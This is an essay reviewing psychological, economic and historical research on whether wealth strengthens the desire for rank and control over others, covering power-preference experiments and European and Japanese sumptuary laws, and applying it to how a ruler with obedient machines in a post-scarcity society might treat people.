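If people wanted money only for what it buys, those who could already buy everything they wanted would stop gaining from more. For some years psychologists thought they had found roughly where this happens. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily mood did not improve with income above about $75,000 a year, although *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* notes that their opinion of their lives as a whole did. Matthew Killingsworth later collected reports of people's feelings as they went about their day and found no such ceiling.

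Killingsworth and Kahneman resolved their disagreement in 2023, working with Barbara Mellers. They concluded that, on average, happiness rises by about the same amount each time income doubles, but that among the unhappiest fifth of people it levels off at an income of around $100,000.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, disputes even that exception. The three researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and their method allowed happiness to jump there, which their account did not explain. When Arslan reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold, a straight line fit about as well as a curve. Any levelling off seemed to come only after $200,000, where there are few data.

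The absence of a ceiling fits both explanations, because higher earners can buy more and also outrank more people. The figures stop far below the incomes that matter here. They also measure happiness, while the question about a ruler is about desire, and people can keep wanting something long after it stops making them happier.

Grant Donnelly and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires across two studies. Greater wealth was associated with greater happiness only above $8 million in one survey and $10 million in the other, and the differences were modest. Millionaires who had earned their money were somewhat happier than those who had inherited it. Michael Norton, one of the researchers, told *The Atlantic* that when they asked the millionaires how much money they would need to be perfectly happy, most people at every level of wealth said two or three times as much as they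 had.

The ratio form would predict that answer from people who compare themselves with others somewhat richer than they are, for example if someone with 5 million has friends with 10 million and someone with 50 million has friends with 100 million. But people who never compare themselves with anyone would also give that answer if each doubling of wealth brought them the same small improvement. The answer does suggest that people at these levels of wealth still wanted more, though asking what would make them perfectly happy invites them to name a larger sum.

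In 1985 Ed Diener and colleagues surveyed people on the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans and found that the 49 who replied were only somewhat happier than a comparison group of ordinary people. Their fortunes had evidently made them neither miserable with envy nor ecstatic about their rank. The sample was small and included only people who agreed to fill in a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence for any further conclusion.

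In 2020, Wang, Jetten and Steffens studied desire more directly, to find out whether the rich or the poor want wealth more. They asked over 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". People with higher incomes, or who saw themselves as belonging to a higher class, agreed more strongly. The researchers found the same pattern in World Values Survey data from over 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions. Wang described the work in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

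Two experiments then tested whether having more makes people want more. The researchers invited participants to start a new life in an invented society called Bimboola, randomly assigning them to a wealthy or a less wealthy group. The wealthy group chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury skiing holidays, while the others could choose only shabby houses, old cars and outings such as half a day of window-shopping. Afterwards, the wealthy group reported a stronger desire for wealth. They also agreed more with statements such as "My wealth defines who I am", and people who agreed more with these statements tended to want more wealth.

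Random assignment is a strength here because it rules out the possibility that greedier people ended up in the wealthy group. But spending ten minutes choosing an imaginary mansion is not much like owning one, and participants may have wanted money because they had just been thinking about ski lodges. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about the desire for rank, since people can want lots of money without wanting more than others have.

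Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) argue that having high status strengthens the desire for it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, found a similar pattern among 680 adults. Those who felt more respected also wanted status more, but the correlation was only .16, so felt respect accounted for under 3 per cent of the variation in desire for status. The desire for acceptance was more like hunger, since people who felt less accepted wanted acceptance slightly more.

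Mahadevan and colleagues explain the difference by the risks of competing. A person with few allies or resources could lose badly in a contest for status and does better to avoid it, whereas a person who already has them can more safely try for more. If that is right, a ruler with overwhelming resources would have little reason to lower their ambitions. In the same study, people who wanted status more had slightly lower self-esteem and noticeably more anxiety, however much status they thought they had. All the measures came from a single questionnaire, so anxiety might just as well make people want status as the reverse.

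Other findings run against the idea that people want more as they get more. In research described by PsyPost, participants who had imagined themselves as a character they rated low in status were more inclined to buy high-status products. The psychologist Philip Mazzocco concluded that people buy such things to make up for feeling low in status. But buying a large television to feel less slighted may differ from wanting to rise further. If so, people at the bottom would want the symbols of status most, while those at the top would want status itself. Income did not affect how often people gave positional answers in Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, and it did not predict people's choices between the groups in Anderson and Hildreth's. Rich and poor respondents seem to have cared about rank equally, which would mean that the desire neither fades nor grows over the ordinary range of incomes.

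Inequality may affect the desire for rank more than a person's own wealth does. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) drew on two experiments, with 321 and 596 people, and surveys of over 140,000 people in 73 countries. It found that people want wealth and status more in more unequal conditions, and Wang's account for SPSP mentions comparison with others and showing off among the reasons. *Economic Inequality Increases Materialism and Conspicuous Consumption* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by Yan Wang's separate team, found a similar link between inequality and materialism among 89,565 people in 42 nations. In the team's four experiments, which had only 659 participants in total, making inequality seem greater made people more materialistic.

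Countries differ in many ways besides inequality, so the main evidence comes from the experiments, which tested only small, temporary changes in how unequal things seemed. If the effect is real, however, people in a society with one person far above everyone else would not gradually forget about rank. The ruler's position would keep everyone thinking about it, including the ruler's heirs and friends.

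Caring about rank does not always make rich people ungenerous. Anderson says in PsyPost that the desire for status can drive anything from violence to generosity. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy (2015) gave Dutch millionaires a sum of money to divide with a stranger on a low income. The millionaires gave away a larger share than people had in any earlier study of this kind, and they gave more when the stranger could not reject the offer. The sums were trivial to them, and giving to someone far poorer did not change their rank. The experiment shows that rich people will often give when it does not reduce their comfort or rank, but not what they would do if the gift made the stranger nearly as rich as they were.

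### Why people with plenty keep striving

Some billionaires work eighty hours a week to become richer. They may be chasing first place, but there are other explanations, and these have very different consequences for everyone else.

People who badly want wealth are more likely to get it. Suppose that one person in ten is a strong striver, and that strivers are twenty times as likely as others to become very rich. About seven in ten of the very rich will then be strivers, even though getting rich has not changed anyone's desires. To find out whether wealth itself feeds the desire, researchers would need to ask people who became rich without trying, such as heirs or lottery winners, what they wanted before and after. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes were still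 more satisfied with their lives than comparable players. This is good evidence that money matters to people, but it does not show whether the winners had come to want more of it.

Many rich people also enjoy their work, and a founder who likes building companies will go on building them after the money has stopped mattering. Others have a cause, such as curing a disease or sending people to Mars. One way to tell these people from those who want rank is to see how they react when somebody else succeeds. If a rival laboratory cures the disease first, a person who wanted it cured will be pleased, perhaps after some disappointment, but a person who wanted to be the one to cure it will not. Researchers could look for this difference in what people do with good ideas they cannot exploit themselves, or in how much they give when nobody will find out.

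Fear of loss is a fourth possibility. According to the University of Queensland's (2019) announcement of research by Wang and colleagues, wealthy people define themselves by their possessions and feel their identity more threatened when they risk losing them. Someone who feels this way might accumulate wealth as insurance, without wanting to rank above anyone. The test would be to protect enough of the person's fortune, for instance from lawsuits and crashes, and see whether they stop striving for more.

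The clearest evidence on how much people care about rank would come from cases where their rank changes but their wealth doesn't. Published lists of the rich produce such cases every year, because when one investor's shares soar, everybody they overtake drops a place without losing any money. If the people overtaken then took bigger risks or gave more interviews than similar people who had kept their places, the most natural explanation would be that they cared about rank. Individual cases suggest that some rich people would react to losing a place. In 2013 the Saudi investor Prince Alwaleed bin Talal sued *Forbes* for libel after it put his fortune at $20 billion, when he said it was nearly $30 billion. But a low published figure might also hurt an investor's business, and other rich people go to some trouble to stay off such lists.

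Of these explanations, only the wish to stand far above others gives a ruler a reason to mind other people's gains. A ruler who loves the work or serves a cause can go on doing so while everyone else grows rich, provided the cause is harmless. A ruler who fears loss wants security, which may or may not be easy to provide. The surveys of ordinary people suggest that many care about their relative standing, usually along with how much they have in absolute terms, so it would be surprising if rulers did not care about their standing too.

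Selection probably makes the desire for rank stronger in a ruler than in the average person. Whoever wins lasting control of a society is likely to have wanted it more than most people want anything, and to have beaten others who wanted it nearly as much. Heirs aren't selected this way, so a ruler's grandchild might have roughly the same desires as anyone else, apart from whatever a childhood at court had added.

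## The desire to control other people

Control requires other people, whereas a miser can own more than everyone else in the country without ever speaking to any of them. A ruler who wanted control would have to keep others within reach. The effect on them would depend on how the ruler got them to comply and what the ruler enjoyed about controlling them.

### Prestige and dominance

People defer to those who are worth following and to those who are dangerous to cross. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explained why humans have the first kind of deference as well as the second. Humans learn much of what they know by copying, and some people are much better models than others. Natural selection therefore favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them. Copying well takes time spent near the person being copied, so learners also evolved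 a tendency to please the people they wanted to learn from. A young hunter carries the best hunter's gear and laughs at his jokes, and in return gets to learn how he tracks by watching him. The leader has to do little except be good at something and tolerate the follower's company.

Prestige of this kind lasts only while followers gain from it. If the hunter's eyesight fails or a better hunter joins the camp, the young men leave and he cannot stop them. Cheng (2019), in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, gives the example of the "Big Men" who lead many small-scale societies. They cannot force anyone to do anything, so their influence depends entirely on using skills that benefit others to attract followers.

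According to *Dominance in humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, dominant people keep their rank by intimidating and threatening others. Their followers usually get nothing in return except to be left alone. The dominant person has to keep the threat believable, which may mean carrying it out now and then. Dominance ends when people stop believing the threat, because the dominant person has aged or lost allies, or because the people underneath have joined forces. People seek out those with prestige and avoid those with dominance, as the Melting Asphalt blog post *Social Status* points out.

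One person can have both prestige and dominance. Patients may seek out a surgeon for her skill while the nurses fear her temper. Zeng and colleagues add that institutional authority tends to bring out dominance, and that observers sometimes mistake signs of dominance for prestige.

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether dominance and prestige both bring influence among people who have only just met. They put 191 students into small groups for an exercise called Lost on the Moon, which asks what a crash-landed crew would need most. Each student ranked fifteen items, such as oxygen tanks and matches, by usefulness, and then the group agreed on a single list. Afterwards the students rated each other's dominance, prestige and influence, and outside observers rated influence from recordings. The researchers also measured influence directly, by how close the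 group's list came to each student's private one.

Students whom the others rated as dominant or prestigious had more influence on all these measures. The groups liked the prestigious students but not the dominant ones, so the dominant students did not gain influence by being popular. In a second study, 59 people watched clips of the discussions, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at dominant and prestigious students than at the rest. The dissertation *Two ways to the top* (2013) reports that dominant students also lowered the pitch of their voices in the first minutes of the discussion. The groups lasted less than an hour and nobody in them could really hurt anyone. The study shows that a forceful manner works at a first meeting, but not whether it would still work a year later among people who were free to leave.

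Material abundance would probably make prestige harder for a ruler to get and dominance easier. If machines could teach anyone to cook or do mathematics better than a human expert could, people would gain less by following a skilled person. They might still admire skill, as they admire chess grandmasters whom any phone can beat, so a ruler could win prestige by being good at something, but would not need any skill to dominate people. People have brought down many strongmen by joining forces against them, helped by the fact that the guards were human and could change sides. A ruler who had obedient machines for guards and controlled the machines that grew everyone's food could make threats that nobody could hold out against.

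### Control as a means and as an end

People often want authority for the pay or for protection, since those who give orders have to take fewer of them. A secure ruler in a time of abundance would have few such reasons, so the ruler's wish for control would depend more on whether people also want control for its own sake. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought they did, and wrote in *Power* (1938) that once people are assured of moderate comfort they "will pursue power rather than wealth".

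Economists have tested this by offering people control that brings no extra money and seeing whether they will pay for it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired an agent with a principal, who initially held the right to make a decision. Whoever made the decision picked a project and chose how much effort to put into it. Effort was costly but made success more likely, and a success paid both people. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At that level of effort, she should value keeping the decision and giving it away equally.

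Both options are in effect gambles with known odds and known prizes for the two people. The researchers next offered the principal the same gambles with no decision attached and asked how much guaranteed money each was worth to her. Suppose she valued the gamble from keeping the decision at 100 and the one from handing it over at 117. She had treated the two as equally good when a decision was attached, so the right to decide must have been worth 17 to her. On average the difference was about 17 per cent, and a large majority of principals put a positive value on the right to decide.

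This method separates money from the other reasons people keep a decision, but it does not show what those reasons are. A principal who keeps the decision determines her own pay and the agent's, and also prevents the agent from determining hers. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish the wish to affect another person's payoff from the dislike of being affected by someone else's decision. The two motives have very different consequences for anyone living under a ruler, because someone who only dislikes being subject to others could be content with a private income and a secure home, without ruling anyone.

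In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel separately measured three reasons people may value the right to make a decision, apart from its outcome. People may like choosing (freedom), like affecting others (power) or dislike being affected by others' choices (interference). Dislike of interference best explained the participants' behaviour. Most of them did not value decision rights for the freedom or the power.

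### Paying to decide someone else's pay

Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, found that some people will pay to decide something that affects only another person. In their Power Game, two people were each due $12.30, and one could pay to set the other's payment at anything from nothing to $16.30. The price varied between rounds, from $2 down to a 25-cent bonus for deciding.

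A generous person would pay 25 cents to give a stranger four dollars more, and a spiteful person might pay to take money away, so paying does not by itself show a taste for power. The second part of the game separates these people from those who like deciding. Suppose someone paid $1 and gave her partner $5. She later has to choose between two fixed outcomes: $11.30 for her and $5 for the partner, or $12.30 each. If she wanted the partner to have $5, she should pick the first. If she picks the second, she cannot have paid to give the partner $5, and most likely paid to be the one who chose the amount.

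The players were 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University. About 64 per cent paid something at least once, but when they were offered the same outcomes as fixed options, they turned down 55 per cent of them. Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 students who chose consistently, meaning each had a single price above which they stopped paying. Nearly half never paid. Another 27.5 per cent paid to decide but never for the outcome alone, and they were willing to give up $1.08 on average, about 9 per cent of their money. Pikulina and Tergiman say that 36 per cent had preferences about power, but this includes a few people who disliked it. Without them, the figure is 32 per cent, including some who also cared what their partner got.

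The students who paid only for power had no settled plan for their partners' pay. They gave $9.91 on average, which left their partners $2.39 worse off than if nobody had decided for them. Students who cared about their partner's pay nearly always gave the full $16.30. In two rounds the decider's own pay was the same $12.30, and only 41 per cent of the power-seekers gave the same amount both times, compared with 97 per cent of those who cared about their partner's pay. The power-seekers differ from Rousseau's rich, who need other people to be wretched. A ruler with the same tastes would not aim to make anyone poor, but people's incomes could rise and fall for no reason they could discover.

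Pikulina and Tergiman changed the game in several ways to find out what the payers enjoyed. When the most a student could give was $12.30, 21 per cent still paid for power, but they would give up only 60 cents on average. The chance to be generous was evidently part of the attraction. When a charity took the partner's place, only 4 per cent paid for power, so the pleasure of picking a number cannot explain the main result. When paying only made a computer draw the partner's pay at random, just one student out of 47 (2 per cent) paid.

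The last result may explain why Neri and Rommeswinkel found so little taste for power. According to Pikulina and Tergiman, people in Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment could only change the odds of what others received. People may want to decide what happens to someone but care little about changing the odds. But the samples are small, and the charity result may have another explanation, since few people would enjoy reducing a charity's money.

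*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) used a larger and more varied sample, recruited online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One gave both strangers 2,000 points, and the other gave one of them 3,000 and the other a sum that was adjusted until the participant was indifferent between the options. Participants could then choose between the same two options for a new pair of strangers or let another participant choose. The option chosen did not affect their own pay, and their earlier choices had shown that they were indifferent between the two. Anyone who paid to make the choice was therefore paying for something other than the result.

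Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could find such a pair of options, 41.4 per cent paid to choose, 39.8 per cent would not pay either way, and 18.8 per cent gave up money to avoid choosing. Those who paid to choose gave up an average of 8.2 per cent of their 2,000 points, close to the share in the Power Game. The results differ more in how many people liked or disliked power, perhaps partly because of the size of the steps in price. The smallest price in the Power Game was 25 cents, while the average payer in the later study gave up about 14 pence and the average avoider about 8 pence, so many people with such mild preferences would not have shown up in the Power Game.

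| Experiment | What the person pays for | Own pay depends on who decides? | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Keeping a decision that affects both people | Yes | The agent decides |
| Pikulina and Tergiman | Setting a partner's pay | No | Both get $12.30 |
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz | Choosing how to pay two strangers | No | Another participant decides |

The last column shows a weakness in the online study. People may have paid because they didn't want an unknown participant doing a job they saw as theirs, or because choosing was more interesting than watching. The Power Game avoids the first problem because nobody else takes over the decision. It reduces the second by making everyone type something after each choice, whether or not they paid.

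### Who wants control most

Social dominance orientation, which Felicia Pratto and colleagues introduced in 1994, is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Psychologists measure it by asking people how far they agree that some groups are simply inferior, or that it would be good if all groups were equal. People who want a particular group on top can score high without wanting to give anyone orders. Jim Sidanius and colleagues reported in 2007 that students with high scores were more willing to accept less for their own group if this left another group further behind.

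Social dominance orientation is only weakly linked to a taste for personal power. In the data of Gomez-Martinez and Herz, people whose willingness to pay for power was one standard deviation higher scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher on social dominance orientation, or 0.09 among those who had answered the first part most consistently. Willingness to pay for power therefore accounts for less than one per cent of the variation in scores between people. The weight a person gave to equality when dividing money predicted the score better. People who would pay for power were also somewhat more favourable to army rule and to a strong leader who does not bother with parliament and elections, and less favourable to democracy, but these differences were about as small.

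They did not score significantly higher on a questionnaire about wanting control over events in their own lives. This fits the idea that a person can strongly want to run their own life without wanting to run other people's.

The "dark triad" is narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, three traits that tend to occur together. A common questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, has nine statements for each trait. People rate, for example, whether others see them as natural leaders (narcissism), whether it is wise to keep information to use against people later (Machiavellianism), and whether revenge should be quick and nasty (psychopathy). Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2012) combined studies of over 40,000 people and found that all three traits were almost unrelated to job performance, with correlations of −.10 or weaker. Narcissism and Machiavellianism were better predictors of misconduct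 such as theft and bullying, with correlations of .43 and .25 after correction for measurement error, but the correlation for psychopathy was only .07. Even narcissism leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in misconduct unexplained, so a score is a poor basis for predicting what a particular ruler would do.

The three traits would also lead to different behavior under abundance. A narcissist wants admiration and so needs an audience. A Machiavellian manipulates people to get something, and might lose interest in them once machines supplied it. Someone with little feeling for others might neglect them without wanting to control them. None of the three questionnaires directly measures whether a person would enjoy deciding things for others with nothing to gain, as the economists' games do.

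### Owning more and deciding for others

The games support the idea that people desire control separately from wanting to own more. Students who paid for power in the Power Game made themselves poorer. Some may have liked being ahead of their partner, but they turned down the same lead at the same price in the second part, so wanting to be richer than the partner cannot explain both choices.

The games show a desire to decide what happens to other people, which is narrower than a desire to be obeyed. The partners had no choices to make, and they never learned whether anyone had decided for them. People can only obey if they could have done something else. A gaoler who locks the door keeps the prisoner in whether or not the prisoner obeys, but if he leaves it open and the prisoner stays because he said so, the prisoner has obeyed him. A ruler who wanted obedience would therefore have to leave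 people some room to refuse, if only so that he could punish them for refusing. The games don't test whether deference under threat could also make a ruler feel respected.

In a materially abundant society, the desire to be the richest and the desire to control others could lead to very different ways of distributing the same goods. A ruler who wants only to be the richest could give every family a house and machines to supply it, hand over the deeds, and never think of them again. A ruler who enjoys making decisions for others could provide the same things as a monthly allowance that the ruler may raise, cut or stop. The families would eat equally well, but those on the allowance would have to stay on good terms with the ruler. The ruler would also have a reason to prevent them from owning their own machines, since a family that can feed itself gives the ruler less to decide. The Power Game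 suggests that a ruler might also enjoy having room to be generous, such as by choosing which town gets a new park, so some of the desire for control could be satisfied with little harm to people.

The results of these games may not generalise far, because the stakes were tiny. The students gave up about a dollar, and the online participants about 14 pence, to make an anonymous choice that took a few seconds. Nobody has run the experiment with stakes large enough to change the life of either the decider or the other person. Many people who would give up a dollar for the fun of setting a stranger's pay might refuse to decide whether the stranger kept her house.

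But a ruler with obedient machines would give up almost nothing to control people, so a mild liking for control might be enough. When the price in the Power Game was zero, 81 per cent of students chose to set their partner's pay, many of them in order to raise it. The hope that faint goodwill would make a ruler generous also depends on generosity requiring little sacrifice. A ruler could easily have both feelings, wanting people to be well off while also wanting to decide whether they were. About one student in twenty had both, paying extra to set their partner's pay while also caring how much the partner received.

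## Sumptuary laws and other ways of holding people down to preserve distinction

A person can move ahead of others by gaining something or by making them lose something. If a merchant's wife starts dressing as well as a countess, the countess can buy a finer gown or persuade the authorities to forbid merchants' wives to wear such gowns. For centuries, elites in Europe and Asia took the second approach through sumptuary laws, which limited what people of a given class could wear, eat or own. These laws are useful evidence about how a post-scarcity ruler might behave, because elites often passed them when the people below them were getting richer.

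### Who could wear what

In thirteenth-century Spain only the king could legally wear a scarlet rain cape, according to *Common Threads* (Wilson, 2016). In 1356 Florence forbade women to wear buttons without buttonholes. In 1363 the English Parliament allowed only knights and clerics above a certain income to wear linen in summer. *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) describes an English law of 1483 that reserved cloth of gold and purple silk for the king, the queen and the king's mother, children and siblings, and barred other nobles from wearing them, however rich they were.

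A few old families controlled Nuremberg's council for centuries. *Sumptuary Law in Nurnberg* (Greenfield, 1918) describes the city's rules for weddings, christenings and funerals as well as dress. In a 1657 ordinance, the city complained that extravagant fashions had left the classes "barely to be known apart". A 1703 ordinance from Schwäbisch Hall required people to dress according to their "rank, station and status", under threat of confiscation, fines or prison (translation in GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents).

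Japan had similar laws under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from the early seventeenth century until 1867. *The Restrictive Laws of Clothing in the Edo Period* (Nishimura, 1980) examines the rules of the shogunate and six regional domains between 1615 and 1866, and finds that rulers used them to maintain the hierarchy of warriors, farmers, artisans and merchants. In a much-repeated story from 1681, the shogun Tsunayoshi saw a woman so finely dressed that he took her for a lord's wife. When he learned that her husband was a merchant, he confiscated the couple's property and banished them. Many people still got round the rules. According to Samurai Archives' *Sumptuary regulations*, when the shogunate cracked down on showy clothes in the 1680s, fashion moved to subtler designs and techniques.

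Fines were the usual punishment for breaking sumptuary laws in Europe, and authorities tried hard to collect them. In France, people who denounced an offender received part of the fine, notaries had to report violations, and judges or police officers who failed to enforce the law risked punishment themselves. Florence fined the tailor more heavily than the customer and could take a woman's fine out of her dowry. Milan jailed tailors who sold forbidden goods. Enforcement took a lot of work, and few people wanted to do it. In 1427 Florence could not find citizens willing to sit on its enforcement board and had to reassign other officials.

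Other laws aimed to hold particular groups down in several ways. South Carolina's Negro Act of 1740 limited enslaved people's clothes to a list of cheap fabrics and fined anyone who taught them to write. Slaveholders had a practical reason for the second rule, since someone who could write could forge a travel pass, but both rules also kept a visible distance between enslaved people and everyone else.

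### A year of fines in Wildberg

Historians have long doubted whether sumptuary laws had much effect, partly because governments kept reissuing them. Some of the best evidence of enforcement comes from Wildberg, a weaving town in Württemberg, in south-western Germany. In 1660 the town's church court appointed "censors" to look out for excessive dress. Ogilvie's *Consumption, Social Capital, and the "Industrious Revolution" in Early Modern Germany* analyses a surviving booklet that lists every clothing fine between February 1713 and February 1714. In a town of about 1,300 people, the authorities fined 110 people, or one in twelve, for 218 forbidden garments, most of them small items of silk or calico.

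Of the 110 people, 100 were female and 61 were wives. The average fine for a woman was 6 kreuzer, which took an independent spinner two to five days to earn and a maidservant more than six. Penalties could go well beyond the fine. In 1687 the church court refused poor relief to a widow because her son and daughter had dressed above their station. In 1682 the pastor publicly inspected a barber-surgeon's clothes and told him to remove a ribbon from his collar, which started a nine-year feud.

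A long list of fines is evidence of frequent disobedience as well as enforcement. Ogilvie points out that the booklet records only people who could afford a fine on top of the price of the garment, and argues that the fines must have deterred others who could not. Studies of Württemberg inventories, which list what people owned, are consistent with her argument. In one, clothing ownership fell between 1660 and 1780 and then rose enormously after the rules ended. But the samples were small, and the studies did not separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes, such as cheaper cloth.

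Wilson argues instead that sumptuary laws were mainly symbolic and that authorities enforced them half-heartedly, if at all. They did enforce dress codes on outsiders, such as rules that Jews must wear a particular hat. Wilson's article concerns the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, while Ogilvie finds that control in Württemberg grew stricter between about 1650 and 1750, as local administration expanded, so both could be right about their own periods. If so, how strictly rulers enforced these laws depended partly on how many people they had to do it, a limit that a ruler equipped with AI would not face.

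### Why the laws rose and then fell

Desierto and Koyama built a model to explain why sumptuary laws spread as Europe grew richer and then disappeared as it grew richer still. In the model, elites take a share τ of total income and commoners keep the rest. Both groups buy ordinary goods, such as food, and once incomes are high enough they also buy status goods, such as silk. Commoners enjoy status goods for their own sake, while elites care about the gap between the two groups' status goods, which is the difference form described earlier.

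The elites first decide whether to pass a law limiting how much silk commoners may have. If they pass one, they pay a fixed cost for officials and courts, and the commoners decide whether to obey. Commoners who disobey risk a fine and may spend money to avoid detection. Disobedience also raises the elites' enforcement costs, because there is more silk to inspect. The elites foresee all this, so they pass a law only if it is a better use of their money than buying more silk themselves.

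An example with invented numbers shows why growth first encourages sumptuary laws and then discourages them. Suppose commoners spend half of any income above 10 on silk, which costs 1 a unit, and the law limits them to 1 unit.

| Commoners' income | Silk they buy without a law | Silk they buy with a law | Cost of enforcement | Do elites pass the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
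| 20 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 60 | 25 | 22 | 10 | No |

When the commoners' income is 12, they could not afford to break the law anyway. At 20, they obey it because the fine would hurt. Enforcement then costs the elites 2 and widens the gap by 4, whereas spending 2 on their own silk would widen it by only 2. At 60, the commoners can afford to ignore the law. Enforcement would cost the elites 10 and widen the gap by 3, so they do better to spend the 10 on silk.

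The model also predicts that growth has less influence on lawmaking where elites take a very large share of income, because commoners have little chance of catching up. In one extension, a new elite of bankers and merchants, such as the Medici in Florence, is so rich that it can easily outspend everyone else and has less need of sumptuary laws. The model assumes that elites care about the gap between themselves and commoners, so evidence that they did must come from historical sources.

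### What the records of laws can show

Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 sumptuary laws passed across Europe between 1100 and 1850 and compared them with estimates of income per person. Countries with middle incomes passed the most laws, while the poorest and richest passed few. At low incomes, an extra $100 per person, in 1990 prices, was associated with about two more laws per century.

This pattern does not clearly hold when each country is compared only with itself at other times. Desierto and Koyama made that comparison, using country fixed effects, because rich and poor countries differ in religion, government and much else. In *The Political Economy of Status Competition*, the estimate falls from about 2.4 extra laws to 1.8, with a standard error of 1.9, which is compatible with no effect. Desierto and Koyama attribute the loss of precision to the small amount of data. That is plausible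 with only 50 observations, but the country figures are still no more than suggestive.

The list of laws is also incomplete. Wilson reports that Neithard Bulst and his researchers have collected more than 3,500 from German-speaking areas alone. Unless the two projects count laws differently, the European list must leave out at least two-thirds of those laws. If historians have searched the archives of prosperous cities more thoroughly, the list will exaggerate how many laws those cities passed relative to others.

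Desierto and Koyama had a better way of isolating the effect of income in Italian cities. When plague killed many workers, the survivors could demand higher wages, so an outbreak made ordinary people richer for reasons that had little to do with local politics. The researchers compared the timing of outbreaks with more than 300 sumptuary laws that over 40 cities passed between 1100 and 1500, and found that cities passed more laws in the two decades after an outbreak. Before the Black Death reached Italy, the cities that later suffered most from plague had passed laws at about the same rate as the others.

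Desierto and Koyama estimate that one plague outbreak led a city to pass about a fifth more laws than it otherwise would have. They write that an outbreak increased the number of laws "by 1.2", but this figure is a ratio, with estimates ranging from 1.18 to 1.22. The data contain only one law for every nine decades of a city's history, so 1.2 extra laws per decade would have been roughly ten times the average. Another method in the same table gives about 0.13 extra laws per decade, slightly more than the average. By both methods, plague led to more laws, but the estimates of how many differ widely.

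The researchers also expected the effect to be weaker under despots, who took a larger share of income than republican councils did. An outbreak led to 0.085 extra laws per decade in cities with a single ruler and 0.139 elsewhere. Neither the first figure nor the difference between the two is statistically significant, so the data do not establish that despots responded less. The difference is clearer between cities that had set up communes, or self-governing associations of citizens, by the twelfth century and those that had not. Outbreaks led to more laws in the first group and had no visible effect in the second.

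### Other reasons for the same laws

Lawmakers rarely said they wanted to keep others beneath them. In 1420 an ordinance in Palermo condemned luxury because Scripture did. In 1616 an abbot in Royal Prussia forbade the peasants on his estates to wear velvet and costly silk. According to *Sumptuary Laws in Royal Prussia* (2010), he also limited engagement parties to a single table of twelve, explaining that feasts often drove the poor into want. Greenfield interprets Nuremberg's rules similarly, as the work of a council that felt responsible for its citizens' morals and household budgets.

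Money was another motive. Venice imposed fines of 25 ducats, eight times the monthly pay of the notary who handled these cases. But lawmakers who only wanted to raise money would have preferred a fine that people were willing to pay to one that stopped them from wearing silk. Guilds, the associations that controlled a town's trades, wanted protection from imports. England's Cap Act of 1571 made most people wear English woollen caps on Sundays and holidays, which supported the cap-makers but did not help nobles stand out.

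Some rich people may have wanted laws to restrain themselves. *Living Nobly*, a blog post by the clothing shop No Man Walks Alone, quotes a 1963 argument by the historian M. M. Postan and his co-authors that the laws were partly meant to stop the rich from ruining themselves through competition. On this view, the laws served as an agreement to slow the race in visible goods that Frank describes. Gillain's *The Fabric of Everyday Life* reproduces a seventeenth-century print of a French courtier who has changed into plain clothes after the latest edict. He claims to be glad because luxury inconveniences him, though Gillain does not find him entirely convincing.

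Wilson describes a suggestion by the historian Diane Owen Hughes that Italian city governments passed some sumptuary laws to limit display by aristocrats. Republican councils would have had most reason to do this, so the finding that cities with communes responded more strongly to plague fits Hughes's explanation as well as Desierto and Koyama's. The plague evidence does not show which explanation is right, because nearly all of them predict more laws after an outbreak. Richer artisans buy more luxuries, which gives preachers more to condemn, city governments more to fine and guilds more imports to fear. Many people also believed that plague was a punishment for sin, so an outbreak could have led a council to ban finery even if nobody's income had changed.

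Desierto and Koyama's data usually record that a city or country passed a law but not what the law said. The contents would better distinguish between the explanations. A moral objection to silk applies to everyone, so a law that bans silk for merchants but allows it to nobles probably has something to do with rank. Many sumptuary laws had exemptions of this kind, which is the strongest evidence that preserving distinction was at least one of their aims. Historians could test this by coding each law by whom it restricted and whom it exempted, then checking whether laws with elite exemptions became more common as commoners grew richer.

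The end of the laws also has more than one explanation. As clothes became cheaper and shops began selling them ready-made, officials found it harder to tell who was breaking the rules, and the guilds that had helped enforce them lost power. French critics pointed out that people barred from one luxury bought another. But England passed no new sumptuary laws after 1604, before most of these changes, so politics probably mattered there too. The encyclopedia entry *Sumptuary Laws* argues that the laws turned into luxury taxes and import restrictions rather than simply ending.

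### Paying to make others poorer

Some people will pay to make others poorer even in laboratory games, which remove most of the respectable reasons for holding people back. In 2001 the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald put people in groups of four and gave them unequal amounts of money, partly through bets and partly through arbitrary gifts. Each player could then pay to "burn" the others' money, at a price of up to a quarter of the amount destroyed. Most players burned some, and the richest players lost the most. Poorer players seemed to care whether the others deserved what they had. Richer players burned the money of rich and poor alike, perhaps because they expected others to burn theirs.

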